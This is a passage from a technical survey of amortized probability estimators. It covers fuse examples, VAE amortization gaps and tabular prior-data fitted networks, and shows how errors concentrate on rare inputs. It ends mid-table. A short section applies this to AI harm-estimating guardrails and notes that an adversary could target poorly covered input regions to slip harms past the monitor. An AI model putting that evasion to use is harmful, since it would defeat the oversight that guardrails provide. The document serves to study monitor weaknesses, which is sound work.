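# Where amortized probability estimates break down in rare, high-stakes regions

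## What an amortized estimate is, and why rare inputs are its weak point

An amortized estimator is a neural network that, after a long period of training, returns in one fast pass a probability that would otherwise take a long calculation for each new case. Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser (2024), in *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference*, trace the name to accounting, where to amortize an asset is to write off its initial cost bit by bit. Similarly, the computation spent on training is spread over the many quick estimates that follow. Scientists use these networks to fit models of the early universe, brain circuits and river basins, and engineers use them to fill in missing entries in tables of data. Some AI safety researchers would like to use them to estimate how likely an action is to cause serious harm, so that a machine can block the action in time.

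The network's estimates are weakest on rare inputs, such as those involving severe harms. Training lowers the network's average error over the training data, and errors on inputs that rarely appear there have very little effect on that average.

### Posteriors and predictions

Suppose a factory buys fuses in batches. From experience, the buyer believes that nine batches in ten are good, with 1% of the fuses failing, and that one in ten is bad, with 20% failing. These starting beliefs are the *prior*. The buyer tests ten fuses from a new batch and two fail. A bad batch produces that result about 30% of the time, and a good batch about 0.4% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the products to add up to one. The products are 0.1 × 0.302 for a bad batch and 0.9 × 0.0042 for a good one,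 so the probability that the batch is bad is 0.89 after rescaling. The rescaled probabilities are the *posterior*.

The buyer probably cares more about the next fuse than about the label on the batch. The *posterior predictive* is the probability of a new outcome, averaged over all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. For the next fuse it is 0.89 × 0.20 + 0.11 × 0.01, or about 0.18.

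With two hypotheses, this takes a minute by hand. A model with twenty unknown quantities, each limited to ten possible values, has 10²⁰ hypotheses, and in most real models the unknowns vary continuously. The standard workaround is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which takes a long walk through the space of hypotheses. At each step, the program proposes a small change to the current hypothesis, computes how well the changed version explains the data, and accepts or rejects it by a rule that makes the walk spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Averaging the predictions of the visited hypotheses then gives the posterior predictive. The walk can take many thousands of steps, and after any finite number nobody can be certain that it has reached every region that matters. Variational inference is quicker but rougher. It adjusts a distribution from a simple family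 until it is close to the posterior.

Both methods have to run again whenever new observations arrive, as Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025) note in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*. That is tolerable for a single study, but Zammit-Mangion and colleagues give the example of NASA's Orbiting Carbon Observatory-2 satellite, which records about a million light spectra a day. Each spectrum needs its own fit through a physics model to estimate carbon dioxide.

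### Training a network to skip the calculation

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple recipe for training a network to return the posterior predictive directly. For the fuses, a program picks a type of batch, choosing a good one nine times in ten. It draws eleven fuses from that batch and records which of them fail. It gives the network ten of the results and holds back the eleventh, and the network returns a probability that the eleventh fuse fails. The program scores this probability against what happened, adjusts the network's weights slightly to improve the score, and starts again with a new batch.

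The network can learn a posterior without anyone computing one. Among all the simulated batches with two failures in ten, the eleventh fuse fails about 18% of the time, so 0.18 is the single answer that scores best over those batches. The method requires only a prior that a program can sample from. On one family of problems with no exact solution, the network of Müller and colleagues was more than 200 times as fast as a common shortcut that fits one best setting of the unknowns, and 1,000 to 8,000 times as fast as a leading MCMC sampler.

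The *amortization error* is the difference between the network's answer and the answer exact inference would give for the same input. Measuring it requires a *reference answer* from a slow, trusted calculation, which is awkward because people train these networks to avoid that calculation.

### What the training score counts

The network is usually scored by *log loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the outcome that occurred. If that probability was 0.5, the loss is 0.69 nats; if it was 0.001, the loss is 6.9 nats.

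Even the exact probability incurs some loss, because outcomes are partly chance. What training can remove is the excess. Suppose the exact probability of harm for some input is p and the network returns q. The expected log loss is then −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and subtracting what it would have been with q equal to p leaves

KL(p, q) = p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*, a measure in nats of how much one loses by using one probability distribution in place of another. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Now average over all inputs x, with w(x) for the share of training examples in which x occurs and H(x) for the loss that the exact answer would incur anyway:

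average log loss = Σ w(x) × [H(x) + KL(p(x), q(x))].

The H terms don't depend on the network. Müller and colleagues derived this result for their networks, and *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) proves it for any predictor and any distribution of tasks. Lowering the log loss therefore means lowering a sum of per-input errors, each weighted by how often its input occurs.

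In a made-up case that shows the effect of the weights, one input in 100,000 falls in a region where the exact probability of harm is 0.3 but the network returns 0.001. On all other inputs, the exact probability is 0.50 and the network returns 0.49.

| Inputs | Share of training examples | Exact probability | Network's answer | KL on each input (nats) | Added to the average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
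| Rare region | 0.001% | 0.30 | 0.001 | 1.46 | 0.0000146 |
| All others | 99.999% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.00020 | 0.00020 |

Correcting the trivial error lowers the average loss by roughly 14 times as much as correcting the dangerous one. For the rare region to contribute as much to the loss as the common inputs, the network would have to put the probability of harm there at around 10⁻³⁰. The result also doesn't depend on the choice of 0.50, an odd figure for a system in which most inputs are safe. If the common inputs have a true probability of 0.001 and the network returns 0.002, the error adds about 0.00031 nats to the average loss, 21 times as much as the dangerous error adds.

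A good objection to this argument is that the exact answer has the lowest KL at every input, so it also has the lowest average KL however the inputs are weighted, as long as every input has some weight. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues call this property average optimality, and it means that a perfect network would be right in the rare region too. The weighting matters when a network is imperfect, because it is too small to represent every exact answer, has seen too few examples, or was optimised too briefly or settled on a poor solution. Real networks are imperfect, and examples are scarcest in the rare region. A million training examples contain about ten from it, of which about three end in harm. Each of those three causes a large update to the network's parameters, since an outcome given a probability of 0.001 produces a loss of 6.9 nats, compared with 1.2 for the exact answer. But three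 such updates in a million examples are few, and the network also applies to the region what it has learned from the many safe inputs that resemble it.

*Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mismatch in scientific work. Training minimises a loss averaged over everything the simulator produces, but the scientist needs accuracy at one particular observation, so the choice of training examples determines where the network is reliable. The paper adds that some simulators occasionally produce enormous values, and a few of these can dominate the loss and spoil the fit everywhere else. A rare error therefore goes uncorrected only if the loss on each occurrence stays moderate, as 1.46 nats does.

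Testing this pattern directly requires known true probabilities. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) trained a language model on 1.5 million sentences of web text and treated its output as a language, because they could compute the exact probability of any sequence in it. They then trained new models, some from the GPT-2 family and one of an older design, on a million samples from that language. On 500,000 fresh sequences, the new models underestimated the probabilities, and the underestimation was worse for rarer sequences. More training data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The models also gave too much probability to garbled strings. Perplexity, the average score people usually use to judge language models, would not have revealed any of these errors. The models are small by today's standards, and part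 of the increase in error may come from sequence length, since a sequence's probability is a product of many word probabilities and errors can accumulate in longer sequences.

### Other reasons for a wrong answer

An estimate can be far from the truth even with no amortization error. Suppose the buyer tests only two fuses from a bad batch and both hold, which happens 64% of the time. The exact posterior predictive probability of failure is then 2.3%, although one fuse in five will fail. This gap comes from having too little evidence, and the way to reduce it is to test more fuses.

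Or suppose that some batches have a fault that shows only after a month of use. Neither of the buyer's hypotheses covers it, and testing ten thousand new fuses would not reveal it. The prior is wrong, or the simulator that stands in for it is, so even a perfect network would reproduce the wrong answer. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) warn in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* that accuracy degrades when the process that generates new data departs from the training conditions.

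Amortization error is the gap between the exact answer and the network's output, as when the exact answer is 0.18 and the network returns 0.05. Hülskamp and colleagues, who formally divide a deployed network's error in this way, point out that this is the only part that training controls. The different errors look the same to someone who sees only a low estimate followed by a failure, but they need different remedies. Neither more evidence about the case nor a larger network corrects a wrong prior, and a larger network may reproduce it more exactly.

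### Rare inputs and impossible ones

Under the buyer's two hypotheses, ten failures in ten tests should occur in about one batch in 100 million. Such a record is a *rare input*, one that the training distribution can produce but seldom does. Bayes' rule still gives a definite answer, which is that the batch is almost certainly bad and the next fuse will fail with probability 0.20. But a network trained on a million simulated batches has almost certainly had no such record in its training data, so its answer will be a rough extrapolation from similar records.

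The exact answer is also of little use here. Anyone who saw ten out of ten fuses fail would suspect a third kind of batch that the simulator doesn't include. An input that is extremely rare under the simulator often indicates that the simulator is wrong, so amortization error and a wrong prior tend to occur together.

A different problem arises when the simulator cannot produce the record at all, such as when it models each fuse only as "holds" or "fails" and the record shows one that has melted its casing. Both hypotheses give this record probability zero, so the posterior under Bayes' rule is undefined. Training places no constraint on the network's answer for such an *out-of-support input*. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) describes its own approximation as "valid only over the support of the training simulator". The network still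 returns a number, and nothing in that number distinguishes it from a sound estimate.

One remedy for rare inputs is to train on more of them. Kelly and colleagues give extra weight to simulations that resemble the observed data. The weights depend only on the data, not on the hypothesis behind them, so the exact answer for each input stays the same while the network trains more on inputs near the one that matters. But this requires knowing that input in advance, and a network trained around one observation loses much of the benefit of amortization. Weighting can't help with an out-of-support input, because there are no examples to weight.

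### Calibration and relative error

Most checks on a probability estimator test its *calibration*, which is how closely its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, averaged over a group of cases. If 60% of the patients given a cancer risk of 0.6 turn out to have cancer, the classifier is calibrated at that score. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) uses this example to show that a calibrated score can still be wrong for individual patients. The patients with a score of 0.6 might include one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which 20% do. The score would then match the rate for the whole group but be badly wrong for every patient in either subgroup. In a simpler example from *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), a calibrated predictor may give heads a probability of 50% because the coin is fair, or because the predictor cannot tell apart two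 coins with opposite biases.

An average can hide the rare region in the table in the same way. Suppose a network returns 0.001 for each of a million inputs. The true probability is 0.3 for ten of them and 0.000997 for the other 999,990. The average true probability is 0.001, so the network is perfectly calibrated on the group, but its estimate is too low by a factor of 300 on ten inputs. Hülskamp and colleagues found a real but milder case in networks whose answers they could compare with slow sampling. The networks were well calibrated on average but still differed from the reference answer on particular inputs.

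*Tail miscalibration* is a failure of calibration for very small stated probabilities or very unusual inputs. A calibration test would catch it in principle, but testing a stated probability of one in a million against observed frequencies takes several million cases.

The choice of error measure also matters when probabilities are small. If the true probability of harm is one in 10,000 and the estimator returns one in a million, the absolute error is only about 0.0001, but the estimate is too low by a factor of 100. Over a million actions, the estimator would predict one harm when the expected number is 100. LeBrun and colleagues measured error as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which captures this factor, but most training scores do not. Squared error, a common alternative to log loss, is about 0.00000001 here. Log loss gives a larger penalty, about 0.00036 nats,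 but this is still small for a hundredfold error, and it shrinks further as the true probability falls. If the estimator instead returned one in 100 for the same input, a hundredfold error in the cautious direction, the log loss penalty would be about 26 times as large.

### Why a harm estimator meets all of this

A *harm estimator* is a learned model that returns the probability that an action or output leads to a specified harm. Its obvious use is in a *guardrail*, a rule that blocks an action when its estimated probability of harm passes a threshold. With the threshold at 0.01, the errors on common inputs in the worked example don't change the decision, because the guardrail blocks the action at both 0.49 and 0.50 and allows it at both 0.001 and 0.002. The error in the rare region turns a block into a pass, which produces *false negatives*, harmful actions that the estimator rates as safe.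 A system that handles ten million requests a day would receive about 100 from this region and let through about 30 harms.

Other difficulties come from using the estimate as a guardrail. The worst harms have few or no recorded cases, so developers have to invent or simulate training examples, and these may leave out what actually goes wrong. There is also little evidence about the effects of new kinds of action. The tolerable probability of a catastrophe is tiny, so relative error matters more than absolute error, but test sets of a practical size mostly measure average calibration on ordinary inputs. Finally, inputs that were rare in training may be common in use. Someone trying to get past the guardrail will look for inputs that the training data covered poorly, and if they find a region that made up one training input in 100,000, they can send every request from it.

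## Variational autoencoders: measuring the gap one input at a time

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks trained together on a collection of data such as photographs or articles. For images, one network, the *generator*, turns a short list of hidden numbers into an image. The hidden numbers are the unseen cause of the image, much as the type of batch was the unseen cause of the fuse failures. The other network, the *recognition network*, takes an image and estimates the posterior over the hidden numbers behind it, usually as a bell curve for each number. Computing that posterior exactly takes too much computation, so the recognition network serves as an amortized estimator. From about 2017, several groups measured how far its estimates are from the exact posterior.

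### Splitting the error in two

Scoring a guess seems to require the true posterior, which nobody has. The *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO, gets around this. For an image x and a guess q, it is

ELBO(q) = average of [ln p(x, z) − ln q(z)] over hidden numbers z drawn from q,

where p(x, z) is the probability that the generator picks z and then produces x. Every term is computable, and a little algebra gives

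ln p(x) = ELBO(q) + KL(q, posterior).

The KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds ln p(x), the log of the "evidence". For a fixed generator, any change to q that raises the ELBO also brings q closer to the posterior. In the fuse example, two failures in ten tests have a total probability of 0.034, whose logarithm is −3.383. If someone guesses a 0.7 probability of a bad batch when the exact answer is 0.89, the ELBO is −3.516. The shortfall of 0.133 nats is the KL divergence between the guess and the exact posterior.

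A recognition network can return only guesses from a fixed family, such as independent bell curves. Call the best member of that family for one particular image q*. The shortfall, or *inference gap*, then has two parts:

ln p(x) − ELBO(q) = [ln p(x) − ELBO(q*)] + [ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q)].

The first bracket is the *approximation gap*, the distance between the true posterior and q*, the best member of the family. The second is the *amortization gap*, the loss from using the network's output instead of q*. The amortization gap doesn't contain ln p(x), so measuring it only requires finding q* for each image.

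*From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) divides the second bracket further, into the loss that remains under the best possible network weights and the loss that arises because training has not reached those weights. The older experiments measured the two together.

### Optimising the guess for each image

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, found q* separately for each image. They first trained VAEs on handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), with each colour value in the photographs reduced to on or off. Then, for each image, they started from the prior instead of using the recognition network, and adjusted the guess by gradient steps until the ELBO stopped rising. This was so slow that they used only 1,000 images each of digits and clothing, and 100 photographs.

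They also needed ln p(x) to calculate the approximation gap. They estimated it with two computationally intensive sampling methods and kept the higher result, since both give lower bounds. For images simulated from the models, they could also compute an upper bound, which was within 0.1 nats of the lower bound for digits and clothing and within 1 nat for photographs.

They repeated all this with a flexible family, which bends the bell curves through a series of learned transformations. The average gaps, in nats per image, were:

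| Images | Family of guesses | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | Independent bell curves | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Digits | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Clothing | Independent bell curves | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Clothing | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Photographs | Independent bell curves | 14.75 | 37.47 |
| Photographs | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 |

The two gaps are about equal for digits, but for photographs amortization accounts for 72% of the total with bell curves and 96% with the flexible family. Cremer and colleagues concluded that poor guesses often came from imperfect recognition networks rather than the limits of the family, although much of the earlier effort had gone into richer families. If the gradient steps sometimes stopped short of the true q*, the real amortization gap is larger than the table shows.

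Some of the improvement that people had credited to richer families may have come from better amortization. Cremer and colleagues kept one digit generator fixed and attached a deliberately weak recognition network, with no hidden layers. Switching from bell curves to a flexible family cut the amortization gap from 43 nats to 13, but reduced the approximation gap by less than 1.5 nats. The flexible family's extra parameters had mostly served to make the recognition network bigger. Enlarging the network directly also cut the amortization gap, from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on clothing images.

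The approximation gaps in the table are small partly because the two networks train together, which lets the generator adapt to the approximations available. When Cremer and colleagues took the digit generator trained with the flexible family and fitted the best independent bell curves to its posteriors, the fit fell about 25 nats short. For the generator trained with bell curves, the shortfall was 1.4 nats. A scientific simulator or a fixed prior can't adapt this way, so the balance between the two gaps may be different in other amortized estimators than in VAEs.

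*The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) repeats the earlier finding that the amortization gap is often the larger part of the inference gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) applies the idea of an amortization gap to sparse autoencoders, which break a neural network's internal activity into separate features. Like variational autoencoders, these use a single quick pass where a slower search might find a better answer.

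Margossian and Blei (2023) later proved, in *Amortized Variational Inference*, that a good enough network can close the gap completely in simple hierarchical models, a broad class. In some other models, including hidden Markov models, where each hidden state depends on the one before it, no such network can. A network's design can also be the obstacle. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) studies networks that predict a curve from a few of its points by averaging a summary of each point. The average discards information needed for the best guess. Averaging products of the summaries restores it, and the gap then shrinks by a factor of about 56, instead of 6, when there are ten times as many points.

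### Recognition networks that overfit

Cremer and colleagues computed the gaps in the table on training images, so the figures exclude any extra error on new images. In a separate experiment, they tracked 100 training images and 100 held-out images of clothing during training. The approximation gap was about the same on both sets, but the recognition network overfitted more than the generator did. Enlarging the recognition network increased its overfitting, although it had reduced the gap on training images.

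Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022) isolated this effect in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*. They trained a VAE on digits until its score on test images was getting steadily worse. Then they froze the generator, retrained only the recognition network on the test images, and scored the model again. Nearly all the deterioration disappeared, so most of the overfitting had been in the recognition network. This effect differs from the gap of Cremer and colleagues, which also exists on training data. Zhang and colleagues assumed for their analysis that the recognition network was already optimal on training data.

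Retraining on test data is useful as a diagnostic but can't be done in practice. Their practical remedy, which they call "reverse half-asleep", freezes the generator and continues to train the recognition network on an even mix of real and generated images. The supply of generated images is unlimited, as in the simulated training of Müller and colleagues, so the network can't memorise them. Generated images alone worked less well, because an imperfect generator's images don't look enough like real ones. On black-and-white digits, the mix lowered the average score from 0.200 to 0.187 bits per pixel, a reduction of about 10 bits per image. On CIFAR-10, the relative improvement was smaller, from 4.592 to 4.572 bits per colour value.

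Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders*, also treat overfitting in the recognition network as the problem. They suggest it likely happens because the recognition network is trained on the same images at every pass, while the generator receives fresh random draws of the hidden numbers. Xiao and colleagues instead trained VAEs on images from a diffusion model, a stronger type of image generator, which was trained on the original images. This gave a smaller amortization gap than ordinary training and a clearly better test score than the method of Zhang and colleagues. Generating about ten times the original number of images was enough.

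These remedies probably help less with rare inputs. A generator produces unusual images only about as often as it has learned to, and as Xiao and colleagues note, a diffusion model can't hold more information about the world than its training set, apart from what its design builds in. If the original images barely covered some region, the synthetic ones will mostly have the same shortage.

Researchers still disagree about network size. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues for restricting the recognition network's capacity, because an overly expressive one generalises badly. Cremer and colleagues found that a larger network did better on its training images but worse on new ones, which supports both sides. A rare input is more like a new image in this respect, so a larger network's low training error is weak evidence of how well it handles rare inputs.

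### Refining the guess for each input

A *semi-amortized* method starts from the network's estimate for an input and improves it with a few gradient steps on that input's ELBO. These steps don't depend on how often similar inputs appeared in training, so refinement suits rare inputs better than the other remedies here. It can still converge to a poor solution, and it can't fix a generator that models the region inaccurately.

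*On the challenges of learning with inference networks on sparse, high-dimensional data* (Krishnan, Liang and Hoffman, 2017) used up to 100 refinement steps per document and trained the generator on the refined estimates. *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders* (Kim, Wiseman and colleagues, 2018) also trained the inference network through the refinement steps, so that its first estimate became a good starting point for them. The method was tested on artificial sequences from a fixed generator, so only inference could be at fault. The ordinary network's bound was 2.1 nats below the estimated true value, while the semi-amortized version's was 0.5 nats below after 20 refinement steps.

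The gains on real data were modest. On questions from Yahoo, perplexity was 60.4, compared with 62.5 for an ordinary VAE and 61.6 for a plain language model. On handwritten characters, ten optimization steps from the network's guess, with the model trained to match, gave better results than 80 steps from a random start.

Refinement takes extra computation, in training and again for each new input. Krishnan and colleagues report that it lengthened training on one set of film ratings from eight hours to a day and a half. In an image compression test, Zhang and colleagues needed seven refinement steps per digit image to match their own method's single pass, and those steps more than doubled the compression time. On CIFAR-10, eight steps added 46% to the compression time.

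Later work has tried to get the benefit without the steps. *Recursive Inference for Variational Autoencoders* (2020) combines several guesses in one pass and reports better test scores than semi-amortized methods on several standard datasets, at much higher speed. Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference*, add a second network that adjusts the recognition network's weights for each input. They prove that the best achievable ELBO can't be worse than without this network, though training may not reach it. In their experiments, the average score on held-out images improved. But the second network is also amortized, so it has to learn its adjustments from the same training data, which contains few examples of rare inputs.

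### Rare words and unfamiliar images

Almost all these results are averages over training or test sets, so they provide little evidence about rare inputs. For a region as rare as the one in the earlier worked example, the 1,000 images that Cremer and colleagues optimised one by one would contain 0.01 inputs on average, and a test set of 10,000 would contain 0.1.

Krishnan and colleagues came closer to the question by studying word counts, where a few words are common and most are rare. For a sample of 20,000 Wikipedia articles, they measured the KL divergence between the network's estimate and the refined one, and counted the words in each article that occur in fewer than 5% of training articles. On training data, the divergence rose with the number of these rare words, with a rank correlation of about 0.88. In a separate test, refinement helped less when they limited the vocabulary to the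 most common words. They suggest that the network needs many passes over the data before it can interpret rare words. Making the network deeper didn't help, but giving rare words more weight in its input usually did.

This is good evidence that rare features are associated with larger amortization error, but the features are only mildly rare. A word found in 4% of articles counts as rare here, yet it appears in about 44,000 of the 1.1 million training articles. An article with many rare words also may not be a rare kind of article. Long articles contain more words of every kind, so the correlation may partly reflect length.

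*Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) measures how much an image's score improves from optimising the guess for that image alone, which is essentially the image's amortization gap. For a VAE trained on clothing images, a random handwritten digit improved more than a random clothing image 99.9% of the time. For a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and shown house numbers, the figure was 88%. The model's own probability estimates were usually higher for the unfamiliar images than for the familiar ones. A large gain from refinement can therefore serve as a warning that an input is unfamiliar. But a collection of clothing pictures would practically never include a handwritten digit, so these inputs are closer to out-of-support than to rare.

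Another limitation is how the ELBO measures the gap. It uses KL(q, posterior), with the guess first, whereas the log loss in the previous section led to a KL divergence with the exact answer first. The order matters for unlikely hypotheses. Suppose the exact posterior gives 1% to a hypothesis under which an action is dangerous, and the guess gives it one in a million, which is 10,000 times too low. The divergence is only 0.01 nats with the guess first, against 0.08 with the exact answer first. Even the smallest amortization gap in the table, 1.34 nats, is more than a hundred times that 0.01.

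## Tabular prediction networks compared with slow exact sampling

A *prior-data fitted network*, or PFN, introduced by Müller and colleagues, fills in a missing label in a table. Suppose a hospital has a table of 500 past patients that lists their ages, test results and whether each had a complication. It adds a new patient whose outcome is unknown. The network takes in the whole table and returns the new patient's probability of a complication in a single pass. The rows with known outcomes are called the *context*. Training follows the recipe described earlier for the fuses, except that each training example is a whole invented table with some labels hidden. The weights stay fixed after training, so a bank or a factory can use the same network as the hospital.

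Prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) give a cleaner test of amortization error than variational autoencoders. Their prior is fixed before training, so it can't adapt to the network's weaknesses as a variational autoencoder's generator can. Their training also minimises KL(exact ‖ network), which penalises underestimating the probability of unlikely dangers more heavily than the reverse divergence does.

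Leading PFNs such as TabPFN and TabICLv2 are difficult to check against exact answers. They learn from tables from a program that draws a random causal network (with up to 32 variables in TabICLv2), feeds noise through it, and shows only some of the variables as columns. Hülskamp and colleagues explain that nobody can compute exact answers under such a prior because a sampler would have to average over the hidden variables and a vast number of possible causal networks, and because the probability of the data can jump or drop to zero when a setting changes slightly.

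### A table problem with a known answer

The original tests by Müller and colleagues included Gaussian processes, models that can be solved exactly, and the network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. On harder problems, their samplers did worse than the network, so the samplers could not serve as a reference. Hülskamp and colleagues designed a more realistic problem and used far more computation for the reference.

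In their problem, a small neural network with random weights takes four features and returns the probability used to draw each label. It has two hidden layers of 8 or 16 units, and its weights come from a standard normal distribution. This model is a Bayesian neural network, and the exact answer is the posterior predictive over all settings of the weights. In one version, the features are independent draws from a normal distribution. In another, they come from the same causal generator that TabICLv2 uses, which mixes numerical and categorical features.

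Hülskamp and colleagues trained new copies of TabICLv2 from scratch on 3.2 million such tables. They drew 512 test tasks for each hidden-layer width, with contexts of 4 to 4,096 rows. For each task they ran 24 MCMC chains, each with 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 further steps, and averaged the chains' predictions. Beyond about 12 chains, adding more barely changed the result, which suggests but doesn't prove that the reference is close to exact.

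On average, the network's loss was only slightly higher than the reference's, and the size of the gap depended on the mix of training tables. Some networks had trained on tables whose lengths were spread evenly between 16 and 4,608 rows, and others on a log-uniform mix, in which tables of 16 to 32 rows are as common as tables of 2,048 to 4,096. Contexts longer than 2,048 rows make up about 18% of training examples in the even mix and 4% in the log-uniform one. The visible gaps were at the context sizes the networks had seen least in training, which were small contexts for the even mix and large ones for the log-uniform mix.

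### A few inputs carry most of the error

The network's error was very unevenly distributed across inputs. Hülskamp and colleagues computed the KL divergence between the reference and the network for each input (a new row together with its context). With 64 context rows, the worst 10% of inputs accounted for 60 to 66% of the total error. With 1,024 or more, they accounted for over 80%. The worst 10% of tasks accounted for at most a third, so the error came mainly from a few rows scattered across many tables, and much less from a few difficult tables.

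They also compared the network's error with that of a single chain used in place of all 24. A network trained on the even mix had 1.7 times the error of a single chain at 64 rows and 5.5 times at 4,096. With the log-uniform mix, the ratios were 3.0 and 11. At 4,096 rows, the network's probability fell outside the range of all 24 chains for over a third of inputs with the even mix and two thirds with the log-uniform mix. A 25th chain would have fallen outside that range for about 8% of inputs. Most of the network's misses must have been small, though, since 90% of the inputs together accounted for less than a fifth of the error.

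A calibration check would have missed almost all of this. One standard check fits a *calibration slope*, which is 1 when predictions are on average neither too extreme nor too cautious. With 64 or more context rows, the slopes for both the network and the reference were within 0.03 of 1.

According to Hülskamp and colleagues, the network's errors lie near the decision boundary, where the two labels are about equally likely. The chains also disagree most there, so we can't tell how much of the difference on any single input comes from the network and how much from the reference. The network's error is clearly several times larger only in total. To support their claim about the boundary, they report that at 4,096 rows, 80% of the error comes from the 20% of inputs with "the smallest predicted class-1 probability". Read literally, those are the inputs that the network rates least likely to belong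 to class 1, which could be far from the boundary. They probably mean the least confident predictions, but the two readings have very different implications for rare harms.

KL divergence also weights errors near the boundary more heavily. Suppose the network's odds are 65% too high. At an exact probability of 0.5, the network returns 0.62 and the divergence is 0.031 nats. At 0.001, it returns 0.00165 and the divergence is 0.00015 nats, about 200 times smaller. So even if relative errors were just as large among very small probabilities, a ranking by KL would place most of the error near the boundary. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the small probabilities that matter most to a harm estimator.

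With large contexts, the network was also underconfident, with its confident predictions slightly too close to one half. This makes the estimate too high for an event with a tiny exact probability, which is a cautious error.

Hülskamp and colleagues conclude that the remaining error is confined to inputs that are rare under the prior, but this is partly an inference. The two training mixes show that error rises where examples are scarce. For the worst 10% of inputs, however, they report how large the error was but not how rare the inputs were, and an input near the decision boundary can be common under the prior.

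### Stretching the features

Hülskamp and colleagues tested the effect of rarer inputs more directly by taking networks trained on bell-curve features and multiplying the features in the test tables by 1.5, 2 or 3. The labels still came from the same prior over small neural networks, so the exact answer remained well defined and the chains could still estimate it.

With 64 or more context rows, the network fell further behind the reference with each increase in the multiplier. At 4,096 rows, the network's shortfall against the reference was larger than the reference's shortfall against predictions made with the true weights. The results from the two training mixes, which had differed little at the normal scale, also moved further apart as the multiplier increased.

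These inputs are rare but still within the training distribution's support, because a bell curve has no outer limit. With four features, a typical row multiplied by 1.5 is farther from the centre than about 94% of training rows, and one multiplied by 3 is farther out than all but about three in ten million. Every row in the test table is scaled up in this way. The test therefore ranges from slightly unusual inputs to ones the network has practically never seen, and it is the study's best evidence that rarity itself increases the error.

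When the labels were numbers instead of categories, the gap at medium-sized contexts came almost entirely from tasks with little noise. In those tasks, the exact posterior narrows quickly as rows are added, but the network's predictions stayed farther from the true value, with correspondingly wider margins of error. At the largest contexts, the network did better than the chains on the same tasks because weighting every chain equally had made the reference too uncertain, so part of the network's apparent improvement there comes from a flaw in the reference.

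### Rare outcomes in other tests

Ecologists have found a similar mixture of good averages and occasional large errors. Parnell, Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Bayesian stable isotope mixing models in under a second*, trained PFNs to estimate what animals eat from chemical traces in their bodies. On simulated data with the usual settings, the networks were 3 to 4% less accurate than MCMC, and their 95% intervals contained the true diet 96 to 97% of the time. Their estimates typically differed from MCMC's by about one percentage point of the diet, but 2 to 3% differed by more than 10 points, and the largest differences were 25 to 48 points.

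The same networks had trouble with extreme values, partly because they return a histogram whose outermost bins cover everything within about 0.0045% of zero or one. In one set of simulations, 23% of the true proportions were that extreme. When Parnell and colleagues counted these as exactly zero or one, the networks' intervals contained the true value 97% of the time. Without that rule, the figure was only 79%, compared with 96% for the samplers. The difference between a tiny proportion and zero is trivial in a goose's diet, but a harm estimator with the same kind of output could not distinguish a probability of one in 30,000 from one in a billion, however well it was trained.

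In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) tested three current networks on simulated patients whose true risks were known. When 3% of patients had the event and the context held 3,000 rows, TabICLv2 predicted an average risk between 2.3% and 2.4%, about a fifth too low. The other two networks, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2, did about as well as a logistic regression designed for rare events.

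A likely cause is the temperature setting. TabICLv2 divides its raw scores by 0.9 before turning them into probabilities, which makes the predictions more extreme. When Ebrahim removed this adjustment in simulations with a 10% event rate, the error fell, by about half at 3,000 rows. Error from this source comes from adjusting the trained network's output, so strictly speaking it isn't amortization error. But the relative effect of the adjustment grows as events get rarer. Dividing the score by 0.9 turns a probability of 3% into 2.1%, one in 10,000 into one in 28,000, and one in a million into one in 4.6 million.

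*Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) reports that an earlier version of TabPFN was well calibrated on tables with equal numbers of each label but biased towards the more common label on unbalanced ones. In a table made up mostly of safe actions, that would be a bias towards "safe". Ebrahim found no similar bias in TabPFN-3.5. The newer version may have fixed the problem, or the two sets of tests may not be comparable.

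### Five sources of error in use

These examples mix errors of different kinds. To separate them, Hülskamp and colleagues start from the network's average log loss on real tasks and subtract the loss of someone who knows the true probabilities. They show that the remainder is

coverage + λ × (amortization + context + transport) + (1 − λ) × off-support,

where λ is the share of real tasks that the training prior can produce.

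| Term | What it measures | Can it be negative? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | The distance from each real task to the closest task the prior can produce | No |
| Amortization | The distance from the exact answer to the network's answer, averaged over the training prior | No |
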